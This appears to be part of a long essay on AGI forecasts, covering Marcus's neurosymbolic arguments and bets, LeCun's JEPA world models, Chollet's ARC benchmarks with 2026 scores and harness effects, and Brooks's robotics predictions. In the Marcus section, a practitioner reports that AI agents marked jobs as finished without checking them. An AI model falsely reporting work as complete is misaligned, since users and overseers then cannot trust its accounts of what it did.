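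Small gains can also add up to sudden ones. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, and at 97% it finishes 54%. On MMLU, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4, two generations later, scored close to the top of the scale. Programmers noticed something similar in late 2025. *November Inflection* (2026) quotes the developer Simon Willison, who said models improved incrementally until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could solve much harder coding problems.

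A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that enough scaling will produce human-level AI, and new abilities could still appear after the curve flattens.

### LeCun: what text leaves out

LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, according to Scientific American. Training makes small adjustments to many weights, but a rule that either applies or doesn't can't be adjusted in small steps. His own objection is to the data the networks learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A very large collection of training text contains about as much data and would take a person over 400,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The child also learns that unsupported objects fall and that people still exist when they leave the room.

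The comparison exaggerates the advantage of sight, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the last and most of those bytes add nothing new. Children who are born blind also learn how the world works. LeCun's argument would be stronger if language models failed at everyday physics. In a January 2022 podcast, he predicted that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because he said no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what happens to the object.

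He also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a small chance, e, of going wrong at each token and can never recover, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that a model can never recover is false. Models trained to reason often detect a mistake and backtrack, and a program that checks their work can make them retry when they don't.

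LeCun set out his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, a network that had to predict every pixel of the next frame would have to predict how each leaf will move. In a JEPA, one network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers, and another, the predictor, predicts the next frame's list from the current one. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the real one. The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car's position and speed, which help with prediction.

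Such a system could easily make perfect predictions without learning anything useful, because its encoder could turn every frame into the same list. Researchers prevent this by adding a condition to the training. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, LeCun and his co-authors require the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Their model has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single chip in a few hours.

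In June 2025 Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a much larger system. They trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. To move a cup, the robot receives a picture of the finished task, which the encoder turns into a list of numbers. The system uses the predictor to test possible sequences of movements, looks for the one that ends closest to the goal, makes the first movement and then plans again. The robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time.

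LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a machine can plan simple actions by predicting abstract descriptions of what will happen. It doesn't show that language models are a dead end, and no published system of this kind yet rivals them at writing software or proving theorems. Companies now train their main models on images as well as text, so an argument about text alone applies only partly to those models.

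### Better algorithms and more computing

When Marcus wrote his 2022 essay, scaling mostly meant larger networks and more text. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, companies have also relied on reinforcement learning and on more computing while the model answers. The extra computing helps much more when something can check the result. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one solution 99.4% of the time, and a program that runs the code or checks the proof can then pick out a correct one.

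Models can also act as agents that search the web, edit files and run programs over many steps. In December 2024, Marcus suggested, with low confidence, that models like o1 would be good at tasks for which companies could create high-quality training data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks.

The evidence from 2026 partly fits this view. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes much faster progress on software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports a University of California, Berkeley, test in which leading agents completed only about a quarter of assignments taken from working professionals. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in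 forecasting AGI. But the prediction "only slightly better than GPT-4" was too pessimistic, because agents now do paid work that GPT-4 could not do.

Companies have also found ways to get more from each unit of computing. Epoch AI, a research group, separates the two sources of progress by comparing how capable models are with how much computing went into training them. If a new model matches last year's with a sixth of the computing, algorithms have become six times more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, two years of algorithmic progress are worth a 36-fold increase in computing.

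The largest training runs may not have grown much since the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger run.

Gains in efficiency support part of Marcus's argument. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. If algorithms contributed much of the recent progress, scale alone was not responsible for it. That would also be hard to reconcile with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated in February 2026, that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training.

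But "algorithmic progress" covers better training data and more efficient networks, neither of which requires symbols. Researchers looking for better algorithms also need a lot of computing power to run experiments.

### Did companies adopt what Marcus asked for?

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak contained more than 500,000 lines of what engineers call a harness, the ordinary software that surrounds the language model, but not the model itself. The harness carries out the model's requests, such as reading a file or running a test, and returns the results, which the model uses to generate its next step.

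In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus took the leak as vindication. He pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it one large set of if-then rules that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized. He wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He gave the same label to AlphaFold, several mathematical systems, and any model that runs code to get an answer. In a November 2026 interview, he said that all the companies now surround their models with traditional programming but won't admit it, because they have staked their reputations on neural networks and because a simple story attracts investors.

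Some practical evidence supports him. The Infobae columnist who reported the interview builds such systems for businesses. He found that models without outside rules marked jobs as finished without checking them, or lost information from the middle of long ones, and that adding such rules helped. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined a symbolic program with a neural one, and the hybrid did better on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 than either program alone.

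The leaked code can also support the opposite conclusion. A University of Virginia lesson on Claude Code describes its central loop as "deceptively simple" and says the harness gives an already intelligent model somewhere to work. By one estimate, 98.4% of the leaked code is infrastructure around that loop, but the count excludes the model's weights, so it does not show where the ability comes from.

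A better test is to change either the model or the harness and keep the other fixed. In *Hot Take*, the programming blogger AkitaOnRails (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M3 scored 24 points under a program that coordinates several agents and 91 without it. The best result, 96, came from a single strong model, Fable 5, in Claude Code. Harnesses clearly matter, but adding more rules can do harm. The jump in coding ability that programmers noticed in November 2025 also came with new models, and Claude Code was already several months old by then.

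Whether Marcus's forecast was right depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe it as integrating neural networks with symbolic reasoning. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a file without permission involves very little reasoning. If any if-then rule around a network is enough, the earliest chatbots with a filter for forbidden words were also neurosymbolic, and the forecast could hardly have failed.

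He has a stronger example in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a symbolic language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

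LeCun's formula shows how much the checking mattered. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of an uncaught error, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about one in 24 million. Lean catches the errors but does not produce the ideas, and mathematicians had used it for years without getting close to this result.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue as a use of brute force that would not generalize. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that Lean depends on a library of more than two million lines that people wrote over several years, which has no equivalent in medicine or business. He also saw the result as confirming his 2024 prediction that methods that rely on checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

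The point about checking is good, but the comparison with Deep Blue is not, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude models for programming, writing and much else. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he led Claude to the right starting point and that it then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also complained about the proof's length, but Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

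Who deserves the credit makes little difference to a forecast of human-level AI. If symbols were the missing ingredient, companies added them within a few years without giving up language models. Even if Marcus is right that a neural network is unreliable on its own, someone who took his essays as a reason to expect slow progress would still have been wrong.

### Marcus's predictions and bets

Marcus publishes dated predictions and reviews them later, which few people on either side of the debate do. In *Review of past predictions*, he listed 25 predictions for 2025 and held 17 of them with high confidence. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 as correct. There was no AGI in 2025, although Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of that year. Models still made up facts, and agents were unreliable.

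Sixteen out of 17 is an impressive score, but many of the questions were easy. He also predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that human drivers would still be a large part of the economy, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for him because he gave levels of confidence, not probabilities.

Marcus made his best business forecast in August 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead. He warned that companies using similar methods and data would have no lasting technical advantage, so OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would fall and profits would be hard to make. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says this has happened, and he is largely right about competition and prices.

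He has done worse at predicting when enthusiasm would end. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI would "soon flame out", which it did not. He also doubted that OpenAI could raise another large sum, and has admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He then suggested, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose to $500 billion that year.

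He predicted that in 2026 people would look back on 2025 as the peak of the bubble. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history on November 19, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Markets have been troubled since, so he may yet be right about a bubble, though not about its date. He also suggested that OpenAI could become "the WeWork of AI", after the office-sharing company that collapsed, and that is still undecided. Even a crash would be weak evidence about what AI can do, because a company can lose money on a product that works.

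Marcus has also offered bets. In 2022 he proposed to Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and Musk did not take it up. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
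- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
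- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he does. At those stakes Brundage needs a chance of winning above 91% to come out ahead on average, so the bet shows he is very confident. Marcus could have accepted it even if he thought he would probably lose.

Marcus predicted that no system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside review, judged him correct. The judges have not yet ruled on the bet. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that translating mathematics into Lean is within reach, although the bet requires success on all 20 papers. Discoveries are harder to judge because the bet allows little or no human involvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191* cites a survey in which 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to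 make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027.

Brundage can lose no more than two of the ten tasks and still win. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is generally impressed by the models, wrote in November 2026 that they remained "remarkably bad" at writing. If they still cannot produce prize-worthy books and screenplays at the end of 2027, they will have to succeed at all eight other tasks.

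## François Chollet: a test of learning new skills, and how AI has scored on it

One of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage is to learn almost any new video game within hours. François Chollet, a French software engineer who spent years at Google, thinks intelligence is this kind of learning. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles to measure it. People found most of the puzzles easy and AI systems failed nearly all of them, so those who thought language models could not handle something new often cited ARC. AI systems have since beaten it and two harder successors, and Chollet now expects AGI sooner than he used to.

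### Buying a skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a high score on a task proves little about intelligence unless we know how much training data and built-in knowledge the developer used, because enough of either can produce almost any level of skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. We can't infer the same about a chess computer like Deep Blue, because its programmers did most of the learning. Chollet concluded that skill at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

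He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. *ARCLE* (2024) gives his formula in full. With fewer subscripts, it is:

I = average over tasks of [ w × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- w is the weight of each task in the average.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible series of experiences from which the system learns, and p(C) is its probability. The sign Σ means that the formula adds up the results for all the curricula.
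- GD is generalization difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system met while learning.
- P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, which Chollet calls its priors.
- E is the relevant experience it gets while learning.

Suppose a task has a generalization difficulty of 6, and a person and a machine both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. The person learns the task from 2 units of experience and scores 6/(1 + 2) = 2. The machine needs 59 units and scores 6/(1 + 59) = 0.1. They may end up equally good at the task, but by this measure the person is 20 times as intelligent.

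The definition allows a machine to be extremely capable but not very intelligent. A language model has processed more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, so P and E are enormous. It could do every office job as well as a person and still get a low intelligence score. Someone who wants to know when machines will match people at work needs a different measure, though a machine that learns slowly will have trouble with any job that keeps changing.

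Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, either. Chollet defines its terms by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain things, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find those lengths. In its commentary on Chollet, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that anyone knows how to measure generalization at all. ARC is a practical substitute. It gives every solver the same few examples and assumes as little knowledge as possible, so that differences in score should mostly reflect differences in learning.

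### A puzzle from ARC

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a pair from a puzzle in the public training set, with # for a colored square and a dot for a black one:

```
# . #        # . # . . . # . #
. . .        . . . . . . . . .
. # .        . # . . . . . # .
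             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . # . # . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . # . . . .
```

The large grid contains three copies of the small one, at the top left, top right and bottom middle. Perhaps copies always go in those three places. Another pair rules that out, because its copies are at the middle right, bottom left and bottom right. Those are also the positions of the colored squares in its small grid. The rule that fits both pairs is to divide the large grid into nine blocks and put a copy of the whole small grid wherever the small grid has a colored square. The new grid and its answer are:

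```
# . #        # . # . . . # . #
# . #        # . # . . . # . #
# # .        # # . . . . # # .
             # . # . . . # . #
             # . # . . . # . #
             # # . . . . # # .
             # . # # . # . . .
             # . # # . # . . .
             # # . # # . . . .
```

The new grid has six colored squares, so the answer contains six copies of those six squares, or 36 colored squares. A single wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

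This takes no language and no facts about the world. The solver does have to see a pattern as a single object that can move, and to match places in a small grid with places in a large one. Chollet chose this assumed knowledge to be as close as possible to what people are born with, including ideas about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. He wanted people and machines to start out equal, but they don't quite, because a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits and has to reconstruct from them a shape that a person sees at a glance.

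### From 2019 to ARC-AGI-2

Two people tried the private puzzles of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the much larger GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That June, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest with $1 million in prizes that later became a nonprofit foundation. To win the grand prize, a team had to score 85% with limited computing power. Nobody won it, though the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, as ARC Prize (2024) announced on December 6.

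Two weeks later, on December 20, ARC Prize published a breakthrough result for o3, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. It scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, or more than $3,000 a puzzle at the same rate, it scored 87.5%. Percentage scores alone do not show such differences, and the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

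ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same kind of puzzle but more complicated rules. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of them. This shows that some people can solve each puzzle without training, but not that a typical person could solve them all. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold to customers scored below 3%.

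The winner of the 2025 contest reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). The big companies' general-purpose models then overtook the contestants. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. On December 4 the foundation announced that four contest teams had also passed 85%, so ARC-AGI-2 finally had a grand prize winner. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, using an open-source system that runs offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

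### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with simple video games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions, but no explanation of the objects, the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block move, notice that a gap opens when the block touches a certain square, and guess that the goal is to get through the gap. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no instructions solved all 135 environments, while the best AI model at launch scored 0.37%.

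The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a human baseline:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Time spent thinking does not count. Chollet's foundation squared the ratio to discourage brute force, but a critic quoted in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* argued that the method was designed to produce low scores. The method also makes scores easy to misread. An AI that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score just under 8%, about what GPT-5.6 Sol got in July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took that result to mean that the model had solved fewer than one game in ten, but the score doesn't establish that.

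Even so, scores rose quickly, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in the spring to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on July 24.

### GPT-6 Astra and the memory between moves

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with a second setup, at a cost of $18,817.

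The two setups differ in what the model keeps between requests. A program sends the model a new request each time it has to act. Under the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. This is like learning an unfamiliar board game while forgetting everything between turns except what is jotted on a card. A person playing this way would spend much of their time working out things they had already understood, and would struggle if they had left out a detail that later mattered. The second setup, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

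Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best score without the adapter. On games that both setups solved at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times as fast.

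A large gap remains in newer models:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Much of the press coverage in September compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different setups. In the same setup, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, when it published its own figure for Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that testers should not use software made for the benchmark, but could fairly use general settings available to every customer as long as they reported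 the settings and the cost.

He had good reason to draw the line there. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game when it had hand-built software, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues later got existing Claude models to about 99% by making them write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, July 2026). Those were the public games, though, and the team reran the games with weaker scores using a second model and kept the higher score.

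The adapter result is better for comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. The standard result is more useful for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under the standard conditions.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median among those who completed each level as the baseline. At launch it had described a tougher one, the second-best of ten first-time players. Astra therefore beat a typical successful player, but not necessarily a very good one. Even so, the result contradicts the foundation's expectation that people would keep needing fewer actions even after AI could finish the games.

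The private test set had 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. The human players were still far cheaper, receiving about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How much practice went into the scores

By Chollet's definition, these scores mean little without an account of the training behind them, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI trained the December 2024 version of o3 on part of the public ARC set, which existed for that purpose. ARC data represents each color with a digit, such as 3 for green. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that later models named the right colors without being told this code, so they had very probably seen ARC data before.

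This does not mean they had memorized the answers, since the official test puzzles are not public. But a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles learns what to try first, such as copying, rotating or counting, so the next puzzle is less new to it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described the fall of ARC-AGI-1 in late 2025 as a victory for optimization.

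Small specialized systems are stronger evidence that the puzzles can be partly solved without general intelligence. In the 2026 contest, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's symbolic program, which has no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Astra's scores are more impressive because the same model also writes software and does research-level mathematics.

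A right answer may not show that a model has fully grasped the rule, either. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models can apply the rule they inferred to closely related tasks. For instance, someone who understood the copying puzzle above could work backward from a large grid to the small one that produced it.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's formula than the earlier versions because it counts how much experience a player needs within a game. It does not count experience from before the game, which for a person means a childhood and perhaps some video games, and for a model means an immense amount of text and possibly many practice games. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn a small, unfamiliar game from as little play as people need. But Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency of learning over a player's whole history, and the volume of Astra's training suggests that it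 is less efficient than people by that measure.

The games also have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, which ARC Prize gave as a reason why it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that ARC-AGI-3 measured fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence, and that there would probably never be a single test for AGI.

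### Replacing a beaten test

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the foundation calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. AI has beaten the first three versions, so some observers may suspect that there will always be another.

The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Retiring a test at that point is normal, because it no longer separates good systems from better ones. Moving the goalposts would mean promising that a pass would demonstrate general intelligence and then withdrawing the promise. ARC Prize avoided this with ARC-AGI-3 by stating at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet was less careful in 2019, when he wrote that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Putting "AGI" in the test's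 name also encouraged people to expect more from it.

A skeptic who would count a model's failure on a test as evidence against AGI by some date must also count a pass as evidence for it. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, thinks a model is as likely to pass a certain test this year as to fail it, and would lower their estimate to 20% if it failed. To be consistent, they would have to raise it to 40% if the model passed, because the two possible estimates must average 30%.

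Chollet now expects AGI sooner than he used to. In 2024 he called language models a dead end for AGI. When o3 succeeded that December, he accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, but said it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. After Astra's results in September 2026, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast forward again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

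His remark about a dead end was partly right. Four years of making language models larger, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 by about five points, and the rapid gains began when companies trained models to reason before answering. But they built those reasoning models on top of language models, so language models were a step toward the systems that beat all three of his tests.

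## Rodney Brooks: dated predictions and the difficulty of robots

While Chollet brought his forecast forward as machines beat his tests, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who linked his robots' sensors almost directly to their motors, has concluded that his own forecasts were a little too optimistic. Brooks led a robotics group at MIT, and companies he founded have put 55 million cleaning robots in homes and thousands of humanoid robots in factories. He doubts that machines will match people's physical skills within decades, though he does not say that they can never match people. He has published dated predictions that readers can check.

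### A scorecard that runs until 2050

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He reviews them every January and has promised to continue until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks explains that he dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year and others "by" a certain year. He labeled a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Once he can judge a prediction, he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In July 2026 he judged seven predictions early because he saw no chance of events changing the result.

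In 2025 he added a mark, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but not in the way people promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032, and to a passenger Waymo appears to offer one. Brooks objects that remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and that gig workers go out to shut doors that customers leave open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his objection. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, their requests for human confirmation piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Even so, a stricter judge could fairly mark the 2032 date as too pessimistic.

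The table lists Brooks's predictions about AI and robots as they stood in July 2026. The verdicts are his own, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives his reasons for most of them. "Closed" means only that he no longer lists the prediction as open.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Academics, then the technical press, report limits of deep learning | By 2017, by 2018 | Closed |
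| The popular press reports that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Closed |
| Investors want more than "X + deep learning" | Not before 2021 | Closed |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| Press and researchers stop using the Turing test as a measure | Not before 2022 | Has happened |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
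| Robot that can get around almost any US home: lab demonstration | Not before 2026 | Closed; still no demonstration |
| The same robot as an expensive product, then an affordable one | Not before 2030, 2035 | Open |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Right, judged early |
| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house: lab demonstration | Not before 2025 | Closed; still no demonstration |
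| The same delivery robot in use | Not before 2028 | Right, judged early |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | Lab 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

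A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028. If nobody ever builds a robot that can help a frail man out of bed and into the bath, Brooks will still have been right. His verdicts are good evidence that he was not too pessimistic about robots, but they don't show that he knows when such robots will arrive. Brooks himself sometimes treats the dates as expected arrival dates, as when he writes that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are in danger because no laboratory has demonstrated one.

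Brooks also grades his own predictions generously at times. When language models took off, he gave himself credit for predicting a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, but language models are a form of deep learning. He was harder on his prediction about conversation. Chatbots became fluent on schedule, but he marked the prediction as too optimistic because they lack a proper memory of past events.

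Brooks bases his late dates on the history of other technologies. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), he estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had a license for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every technology he listed.

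That history is a good reason to expect slow deployment, but it says less about when human-level AI will first exist.

### Moravec's paradox

Most of the open predictions concern things that children or animals do easily. A four-year-old can walk through a cluttered house she has never seen, climb the stairs and open a door with an unfamiliar handle. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily reach adult level at checkers and intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, which people find hard, and drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not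 match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Natural selection has had up to a billion years to improve the parts of the brain that control perception and movement, so people do these things extremely well without noticing how. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought it feels hard because people are not yet good at it, and that the problems themselves may be fairly simple. Engineers should therefore expect a recent skill like algebra to be easier to copy than an ancient one like walking.

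In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the pattern and its explanation. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and picking hit songs is hard for both, but researchers seldom discuss such tasks because they are not interesting. If researchers consider only the tasks on which people and machines differ, the tasks that are hard for people will look easy for machines, and vice versa. He also suspects that reasoning depends on the older parts of the brain, so it may not be a separate skill that a computer can acquire easily.

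Computer vision is a good test of the evolutionary explanation. Sight is far older than language, yet AI became good at recognizing objects around 2012, years before it could write a decent essay. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the 1980s but did not start using suitable chips until much later. The paradox did not predict this breakthrough, and Narayanan thinks that people who rely on the paradox may be equally unprepared for one in robotics.

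The supply of data may be a better guide to how difficult a skill is for robots than the age of the skill. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, language models learn from trillions of tokens, whereas robots need data on touch and motion, and much less of it is available. If that is the main obstacle, companies can try to collect more data, but Brooks thinks many of them are collecting the wrong kind.

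### What the hand feels and the camera misses

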